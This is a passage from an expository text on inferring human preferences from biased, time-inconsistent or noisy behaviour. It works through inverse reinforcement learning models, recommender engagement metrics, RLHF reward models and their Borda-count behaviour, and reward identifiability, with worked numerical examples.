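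## Can an AI system infer the goals of a biased or conflicted person?

Suppose someone smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats departures from a person's best action as random noise, so we would wrongly conclude that this person wants to smoke. We might still predict their next cigarette very accurately, so checking the predictions wouldn't expose the mistake. Some AI researchers have tried to avoid this by modelling particular causes of error, such as impatience or false beliefs, and inferring a person's errors along with their goals.

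### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models a person walking through a small town to find lunch. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Like Laibson's formula, this can describe a person who changes their plan when a temptation gets close.

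The person's route depends on whether they foresee this change. For example, suppose a donut gives 10 units of utility when eaten and −6 one step later, while a meal at the vegetarian café gives 4 and then 6. With k = 1 and delays in steps, these are the values at the start of the walk:

| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café, by the short route past a donut shop | 8 | 1.04 |
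| Café, by a longer route | 10 | 0.86 |
| Nearest donut shop | 5 | 0.81 |
| Donut shop on the short route | 6 | 0.68 |

Evans and colleagues call Alice Naive because she assumes that she will stick to her plan. She sets off for the café by the short route, but when she reaches the donut shop, a donut is worth 7 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 2.83, so she goes in for the donut. Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end in a donut, so she takes the longer route and gets to the café. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* makes the general point that we can't tell how a person plans from their discount function alone.

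Whether we model a person as a Naive or a Sophisticated planner affects what we can infer from their route. This 2024 paper describes that modelling decision, among others, as subtle.

Evans and colleagues infer a person's goals from their route by considering many possible people, who differ in their utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type (Naive, Sophisticated or not impatient at all). They calculate how likely each would be to take the observed route, then use Bayes' rule to find how probable each one is. Alice's route is hard to explain if she simply wanted a donut, because another donut shop was closer, or if she simply wanted the café, because she never got there. So either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must like the café more than the donut shop, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop.

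A person's beliefs can also help explain their choices. Beth's longer route might also have taken her towards a noodle shop that was closed. If she thought it was open, perhaps she wanted noodles and settled for the café. One walk isn't enough to tell whether this or temptation is the right explanation, so the method gives a probability to each.

The method can also infer that a person prefers the option they chose less often. In one example, a person eats at the donut shop on two trips, and on one trip takes the longer route and eats at the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. If the model did not account for time inconsistency, it would infer that they prefer donuts and treat the café trip as noise.

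### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café and rated four explanations of a further trip. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three most likely explanations for each route matched theirs.

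In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but the sample is too small to distinguish 54 percent from an even split. The result does suggest that many people don't simply count choices.

Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that the model is right, since the walker was fictional and the judges may share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. This is hard because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, if we ask real people what they want and then try to infer it from their behaviour, we still need to know which biases affected their answers. They and many other researchers therefore test their methods on simulated people, whose goals the researchers choose.

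### Two systems with different rewards

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) adapts IRL to a dual-system model in which system 1 is fast and impulsive and system 2 is slow and deliberate. The two selves in Fudenberg and Levine's model agree about how good each outcome is today, but Peysakhovich's two systems can have different reward functions, r₁ and r₂, and system 1 can also look ahead.

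The person chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

where a* is the action system 1 favours. The term in brackets is what system 1 loses if the person does something else, and ψ (psi) is the cost of self-control for each unit of that loss.

In Peysakhovich's example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while the smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. If the person will have the snack now, the donut has a value of −1 and the smoothie has a value of 1 − ψ, so the person takes the smoothie if ψ is at most 2.

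If they choose one step ahead, each system discounts its rewards by its own factor, γ₁ or γ₂. The kale now wins if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁, which is higher than 2 because system 2 is more patient. Each further step multiplies the threshold by γ₂/γ₁ again, provided that the person can't change the order later. With γ₂ = 0.99, γ₁ = 0.6 and ψ = 5, the person reverses their choice between one step ahead and two:

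| When they will have the snack | Value of donut | Value of kale | Choice | Highest ψ at which they take kale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −1 | 1 − 5 = −4 | Donut | 2 |
| One step ahead | −0.99 | 0.99 − 3 = −2.01 | Donut | 3.3 |
| Two steps ahead | −0.98 | 0.98 − 1.80 = −0.82 | Kale | 5.4 |

We can't separate the two reward functions from choices for immediate consumption alone. The reward that system 1 would get from its favourite action doesn't depend on what the person does, so choosing the highest V is the same as choosing the highest r₂ + ψr₁. On this combined scale, the donut scores 4 and the kale scores 1, as they might for someone with a single reward function who loves donuts. Choices at different delays help because the impatient system's rewards shrink faster as the delay grows.

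### Donuts and kale on a grid

Peysakhovich tested whether IRL could recover these rewards from the movements of a simulated person on a grid. The grid contained one donut and one kale smoothie, and a walk ended when the person reached either. When the person started in the far corner, they took a detour around the donut to reach the kale smoothie, but when they started close to the donut, they ate it.

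He simulated two versions of the person that calculate the cost of self-control differently. In the naive version, the cost of each step is calculated as if system 1 will control every later step. Turning away from a distant donut therefore has a cost even if the person was never going to eat it, so they keep well clear of it. In the sophisticated version, the cost is based on what the person will actually do later, and they pass one square away from the donut.

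Peysakhovich fitted three models to each version's walks and checked whether they showed that only system 1 liked donuts:

| Model fitted | Walks by the naive version | Walks by the sophisticated version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | Wrong | Wrong |
| Dual-system IRL, naive | Right | Wrong |
| Dual-system IRL, sophisticated | Right order of preferences | Right |

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails because it has only one reward function, so it can explain why the person eats the donut when they start nearby only by giving the donut a positive reward. An assistant that relied on this result would give the person a donut rather than nothing, which would make them worse off by system 2's rewards. Modeling two systems doesn't always prevent this mistake, since the naive model also made it when the person was sophisticated.

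This test favoured the dual-system models because the simulated person followed one of them exactly and made very few random errors. Peysakhovich generated 50 walks from every starting square and supplied the true discount factors, to show that ordinary IRL fails even under good conditions. With real people, we would also have to estimate the discount factors, and we wouldn't know which dual-system model to use.

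Peysakhovich sees an advantage over models in which a person's selves take turns, because we don't have to decide which moment's self to help. We can measure whether an intervention makes the person better off if we assume that system 2's utility is their true utility. This assumption is much like Muehlhauser's suggestion that we should trust the model-based system. The combined score r₂ + ψr₁ only adds the two systems' rewards and doesn't identify either as what the person really wants.

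*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes another way to combine two systems. A robot could model people as acting from habit with some probability and planning noisily the rest of the time, so that each choice comes from one system or the other instead of a compromise between them.

### How accurate must the model of error be?

Chan and colleagues studied a wider range of biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, they made simulated people short-sighted by shortening their planning horizon, and optimistic by inflating the probability of good outcomes. An observer then tried to infer each person's reward function from their behaviour.

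An observer who treated a biased person as merely noisy could infer their goals less accurately than if it had kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond how far ahead they plan. An observer who assumes noisy but far-sighted planning concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much to them. Identifying the right bias but misjudging its strength often did better than assuming noise. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

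Chan and colleagues also found that the goals of biased people can be easier to infer than those of rational people if we know their bias. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely combinations of goals, so an observer needed 2 bits of information to identify the right one. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goals, which revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed about 1 bit. But the observer gained this information only because the researchers told it how far ahead the driver planned.

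Ordinary IRL can fail to reproduce biased behaviour even when it is allowed to make up for the missing bias with an unusual reward function. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) show this in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, using a simulated driver that tended to overlook ice, on which the car could slip. They gave ordinary IRL the true rewards for reaching the destination and hitting obstacles, then let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discounting. The best-fitting model still drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes never arrived. It also largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often.

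Banerjee and colleagues did better by estimating what the driver paid attention to. For 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, they reliably recovered the attention biases from about 12 minutes of driving each. They assumed the rewards were known, whereas Peysakhovich had inferred the rewards and assumed the discount factors were known. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a general framework for such problems, including biased beliefs and limits on planning, but researchers who apply it still have to choose what to assume and what to estimate.

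### People who look only a few steps ahead

The logit rule makes errors depend on how much the options differ in value, but not on how hard those values are to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the problem with a person in a maze who usually goes to an orange star rather than a blue one. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, the person goes to the blue star. They still prefer the orange star but can't search far enough ahead to find the route.

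Jacob and colleagues infer the person's goals and planning limit together. In simulated mazes, their method predicted 44 percent of actions, compared with 20 percent for a logit model, and recovered the planning limits almost perfectly. On human data from chess and a communication game, it matched or beat the logit model, and the estimated limits were related to players' skill.

People may also plan further ahead in some situations than others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allowed for this with data from two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed a busy road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The method learns one reward function for several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything later. It then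 learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. Kim and colleagues tested it on episodes they had held back:

| Model | Actions predicted, road crossing | Actions predicted, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, same mix throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, mix varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
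| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight clearly improved accuracy, and letting it vary helped a little more. But the most accurate model in the table copies what people did in similar situations without inferring their goals.

The new method improved prediction, but it inferred similar goals to standard IRL. The two methods' rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 in the road-crossing game and 0.86 in the highway game. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly better in the first game and about equally well in the second. We know from the games' scoring rules what players were supposed to aim for, but not how much each player cared about speed or safety, so we can't tell from these results whether the new rewards are any closer to what the players wanted.

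Kim and colleagues checked whether their estimates of players' foresight were related to anxiety and impulsivity, as evidence that they had measured something real. People whose estimated foresight varied more tended to be less anxious (correlation −0.30), but after adjusting for game scores, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. More impulsive people changed their foresight more near other vehicles on the highway, but that measure varied a lot between training runs. Better-designed tasks might give clearer results. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) use simulations to choose tasks that reveal how far ahead people plan and how much they remember, and find that no single task is best for every purpose.

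### People who are still learning

Someone may choose inconsistently because they are still learning what they like. A person who watches three comedies and then switches to thrillers may have had the same tastes all along. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

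They first assume only that the person learns to choose well, in the sense that the person's average loss from not always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well on the person's behalf by repeating their latest choice. But the observer can't always learn how much the person likes the other options. Someone who watches nothing but thrillers may love thrillers and hate everything else, or may be equally happy with anything. They lose nothing by their choices in either case, so no method can use this behaviour to tell which is true.

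Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result when the person's choices settle into the logit rule. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers and comedies equally often for the first 20 films, then picks thrillers three times in four. With the noise scale set to 1, the true utility gap between the genres is log 3, or 1.10. If we ignore the learning and use all the choices so far, we would expect an estimate of 0.85 after 100 films and 1.07 after 1,000. The early choices matter less as more accumulate, so the estimate approaches the true value, provided that the person learns quickly enough and we know how noisy their choices are.

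These are mathematical results, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test them on people. They acknowledge that a perfect logit chooser would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly, which real people can't do. Earlier papers address related problems. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) estimates the rewards together with the learner's changing beliefs. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) measures the trade-off between how much a learner explores and how well an observer can estimate the rewards.

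### Fitting two systems to Ana

We can fit Peysakhovich's model to Ana if we treat a day as one step and add logit noise with a scale of 1. On the spot, system 1's pull towards cake must exceed system 2's preference for fruit by 0.85. A day ahead, after discounting, system 2's preference must be larger by 2.20. If γ₂ is 0.99, the answer depends on the value we assume for γ₁:

| Assumed γ₁ | System 2's preference for fruit | System 1's pull towards cake, including ψ |
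|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

All three rows match Ana's choice frequencies exactly, so we can't use those frequencies to decide how strongly system 2 prefers fruit. The model in which habit sometimes takes over also fits. If Ana habitually takes cake, and this habit controls two-thirds of her on-the-spot choices but none of her advance ones, her deliberate preference for fruit is 2.2.

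System 2 favours fruit in every row because we assumed it was the more patient system. If Ana had chosen cake in advance and fruit on the spot, system 2 would have favoured cake by the same calculation. When a person reverses their choice like this, the model always gives priority to the advance choice, as in the economists' tradition that Sadoff and colleagues questioned.

If we also allow for false beliefs, as Evans and colleagues do, Ana might really prefer cake. Perhaps she orders fruit on Monday because she expects Tuesday's cake to be stale, then finds on most Tuesdays that it is fresh. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help us decide whether a false belief or temptation explains her behavior. But we could tell her on Monday that the cake will be fresh, and see whether she still orders fruit.

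## What goes wrong when AI systems learn from clicks and ratings?

We could ask Ana whether she expects stale cake. A video site can't question millions of users this closely, so it relies mostly on what they click and how long they watch. Chatbot companies do ask people questions, but often only which of two answers is better. Both kinds of data can mislead a system about what a conflicted person wants, and pooled ratings also mix conflicts within people with disagreements between them.

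### When longer visits are worse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2024), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps emptying it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, to show that this problem doesn't depend on greed.

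In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user works through a stream of items, such as videos. The user's reflective system gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, but gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Each item hooks the user's impulsive system with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". If it does, the user goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the reflective system can end the visit. The reflective system also decides whether to visit in the first place, based on what is likely to happen.

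An average visit therefore contains 1/(1 − q) items that the reflective system wants and p/(1 − p) that it doesn't:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
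| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | None | 0 |

A platform that measures only visit length can't distinguish between the cases in the second and third rows. If it keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

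Videos that are harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so they aren't always worse. Long visits can also be a bad sign even when people aren't acting on impulse. For example, someone who wants to know how to connect their headphones would rather watch one clear video than four poor ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, as Peysakhovich does in his dual-system version of IRL, that the reflective system's utility is what counts. A platform that accepted this assumption would still have to estimate p, q and v.

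### How could a platform tell the difference?

One method is to ask users how much they wanted to watch. If they wanted 5 videos and watched 8, the 3 extra videos give p/(1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because people who never visit also have no unwanted viewing. Platforms could also survey users to check whether their satisfaction rises or falls as visits get longer.

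Other evidence comes from behaviour. If visits get longer but fewer people come, the content may be moreish and of little value. A platform could also insert breaks, which make little difference to users who are still interested but give hooked users a chance to leave. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that we can't get those assumptions from the data alone.

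Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back. They assume that an impulsive visit makes another visit more likely for a short time, while a worthwhile one has a longer effect. The rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)]

where μ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over past visits, and s is the time since each. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are how many extra visits each past visit triggers on average, through impulse and through utility. They depend on how well the content matched the user's impulsive and reflective tastes. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how fast the effects fade. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time only 2 percent of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37 percent of the other.

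Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on return visits would reveal both sets of tastes, provided their effects fade at different rates and the content is varied enough. The proof also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which rules out a recommender that keeps adapting to the user's history.

The tests used only simulated users. The method could separate the two tastes only when the two effects faded at sufficiently different rates. In that case, recommending by estimated utility gave users the most utility possible in the simulation. Recommending by a mixture of both tastes gave them little more than half as much when the tastes were even slightly opposed. One test used about a million visits by a single user, which would take someone who visited ten times a day about 280 years, so a real platform would have to pool data from similar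 users.

The method also assumes that people keep returning to things that are good for them. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that satisfaction and long-term use go together, but they don't model long-term addiction. By this method, someone who has opened the same app every morning for years out of habit would seem to get a lot of utility from it.

### What people click and what they say they want

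Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets Twitter chose for its users with what those users said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Each user then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

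| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking. Yet users liked the tweets it selected only slightly more than the most recent tweets from accounts they followed, and they liked its political tweets less. The comparison partly controls for people's tastes, because they had chosen to follow those accounts.

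Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by their answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This might change with a larger pool, since engagement ranking had picked about half of the tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

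On Bernheim's view, a survey answer is also a choice, made in a different frame from a click. The audit is good evidence that survey answers and clicks differ on political tweets, but we need a further reason to trust the survey over the clicks.

Some kinds of engagement may be better evidence of people's values than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared the values people said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's ranking promoted. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Replies matched less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative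 (−0.07), perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This weighting could explain the mismatch, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested it causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

### Users who try to train the algorithm

People who know that a platform learns from their clicks may click differently. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model of Kleinberg and colleagues to such users. In the model, a user's reflective system decides whether to start watching something, and their impulsive system determines how long they watch.

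Suppose a funny video keeps someone watching for 10 minutes and a useful one for 4, but they get more out of the useful one. If they always watch both, a platform that maximises viewing time will show them funny videos. To change this, they must refuse more than 60 percent of the funny videos, so that these average less viewing time than the useful ones. Each refusal means giving up some fun now, so it is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that people who don't look far enough ahead end up with whatever serves the algorithm's objective. An extra button for showing disinterest can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look, even if pressing it takes some effort.

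A person may skip a funny video they want to watch because they don't want to be shown more like it. This is another reason to be careful when inferring preferences from choices.

Platforms can also change the behaviour they learn from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a temporary content moderation campaign. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign. This had a lasting effect on its recommendations, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

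### How ratings become a reward model

To train a chatbot on people's preferences, developers usually show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit rule for two options, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other.

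For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, the probability is 73 percent and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27 percent and the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty. This is the same as fitting a logit model of choice by maximum likelihood, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

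The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score higher, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same model of how people choose, so it handles disagreement between raters in the same way.

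### Why pooled ratings amount to a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was, which instructions they followed or what day it was. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

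Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters like A best, but the reward model puts B first. With C's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A. These scores imply that A beats B 42 percent of the time, when the actual figure is 60 percent. More ratings won't correct this, because these scores are the best fit even to unlimited data.

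Training stops when changing any one score would no longer improve the fit. At that point, the average win rate the model predicts for each response equals the response's actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

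This argument assumes that every response can have any score, regardless of the scores of other responses. In practice, the same network produces all the scores, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one response to another, but the preferred response gets the lower score.

The result also depends on which responses we compare. Without C, A would come first. Keeping C but adding three slightly reworded copies of A also puts A first, with a Borda count of 54 percent to B's 52. A chatbot can easily generate many versions of one answer, so the ranking may partly reflect how many versions of each answer it generated. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, but this requires a measure of resemblance.

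How developers prepare the data can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often replace the ratings of each pair with the majority's choice before training. A would then come first, because it beats both of the others. Raters can also change the result by lying. If everyone who likes A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40 percent and A would win.

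### Comparisons don't show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose 80 percent of the raters come from richer families and lose 1 unit of utility if an answer covers the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The other 20 percent gain 20 units. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80 percent of raters prefer the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

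There is a proof that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons affected by hidden context, however many comparisons it has. The ranking is still correct if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, with independent effects that have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because family income affects the value of one answer much more than the other.

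Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of utilities instead of a single score. In one version, each response has a mean m and a spread s, and the probability that a rater prefers response y to response z is

Φ((m(y) − m(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily shrink the spread, because it measures how much the response's value depends on the hidden context.

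Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model wasn't told which criterion applied. The method detected the difference, with the responses explaining 53 percent of the variation in utility in the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 percent in the two halves.

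They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. These are the results for standard models and for a second version of their method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility values:

| Model | Data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
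| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average utility | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, near-worst utility | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the first percentile of its utilities, so that a response had to do reasonably well by both standards. Learning the distribution didn't help by itself. The scoring rule is sensible for dangerous requests, but it is a value judgment that the developers added to the data.

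### Alternatives to a single score

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much harm pooling can do. It divides the best possible average utility by the average utility that a training method achieves, and looks at the worst case. A method called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on this ratio. RLHF does worse, and its ratio can grow without limit if the pairs of responses aren't sampled independently.

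Nash learning looks for a way of responding that no alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it doesn't use scores. In the example with three responses, it would always give A. If the majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would choose among them at random. It can choose a response when no ranking fits the majority's preferences, but it doesn't recover a ranking.

Another option is to collect more judgments from each rater. If everyone makes one comparison and the result is an even split, we can't tell whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of a response. Without such assumptions, the requirements may be stricter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites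 a result that raters must rank at least three responses at a time.

### When one rater disagrees with themselves

The Borda result can also occur with only one rater. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C when fresh but B, C, A when tired. If they made 60 percent of the comparisons while fresh, the data would be the same as before and the reward model would still put B first. B might be a fair compromise between different people, but if tiredness makes this person careless, there is no reason to compromise with their tired judgments.

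Raters often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in only 59 percent of those where their first preference had been slight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same rater gave to similar prompts and responses in existing datasets. Typical raters, not just a few careless ones, routinely gave scores that differed by 15 points or more. Similar responses can differ in ways that matter, so some of these gaps may be justified.

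Random contradictions do less damage because they tend to average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions shift raters' judgments in a consistent direction, and whether that shift carries over into the reward model. If tired raters prefer shorter answers, for example, collecting more ratings from tired people will only increase the model's confidence that short answers are better.

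Ana's choices show how little we can learn about hidden context from two options. If we don't record when she chose, we know only that she took fruit 60 percent of the time. In the version of distributional preference learning that uses means and spreads, this implies that fruit's mean utility exceeds cake's by about a quarter of their combined spread, but the data fit equally well whether her tastes vary a little or a lot.

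Comparisons with other snacks might show that the value of cake varies more for her than that of fruit. A system that scored each snack by its near-worst utility would then probably always give her fruit, even on days when she most wanted cake.

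## Could enough behavioural data separate preferences from mistakes?

The billions of clicks and ratings that companies can record would not, on their own, show which of a person's choices are mistakes. Even if we knew exactly how often someone would take each action in every possible situation, many reward functions would fit that behaviour, assuming the person is rational apart from random noise. If the person might also be irrational, every reward function would fit.

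### Many rewards for one behaviour

Dana runs on three evenings out of four and watches television on the other. Running makes her fit the next day. If she follows the logit rule with a noise scale of 1, running must be worth log 3, or about 1.10, more to her than television. She might enjoy running 1.10 more than television and not care about being fit. Or she might enjoy it 1 unit less than television and do it because tomorrow's fitness is worth 2.10 to her today. We can't find out which is true by watching her for more evenings, since she would run 75 percent of the time in either case.

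Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found a formula for every reward function that fits a logit chooser's behaviour:

r(s, a) = σ log P(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here P(a|s) is how often the person takes action *a* in state *s*, β is the discount factor, and v can assign any number to each state. The formula rearranges the soft Bellman equation. Under the logit rule, an action's long-run value is σ log P(a|s) plus the value of the current state. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward. Behaviour gives us the first term but not the values of the states, so we can choose those freely. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, we need 30 rewards but observe only 20 independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 10 free numbers, one per state.

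The easiest option is to set v to 0 everywhere, which makes the reward equal to σ times the log of the choice probability. Dana would then get −0.29 from running, −1.39 from television and nothing from being fit. We can construct such a reward function for any logit chooser, and it always describes someone with no reason to think ahead.

Choosing a different v is called reward shaping. It subtracts βv(s′) from the reward for each action, where s′ is the state the action leads to, and adds v(s′) to the reward for the next action. After discounting, that addition is worth βv(s′) today, so the two changes cancel out and the person behaves as before. If Dana made no random errors, we would know even less, because a reward of zero for everything would also fit her choices.

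The ambiguity does no harm if we use the inferred reward only in the environment where we learned it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this for the standard models of behaviour, but finds no such guarantee for new environments. For example, if Dana learns that running no longer improves her fitness, she will carry on if she enjoys it and probably stop if she was running to get fit.

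### Anchors and second environments

An anchor is an action whose reward we already know in every state. It gives us one equation per state, which is enough to work out the free numbers. Economists often choose an action such as doing nothing and set its reward to zero.

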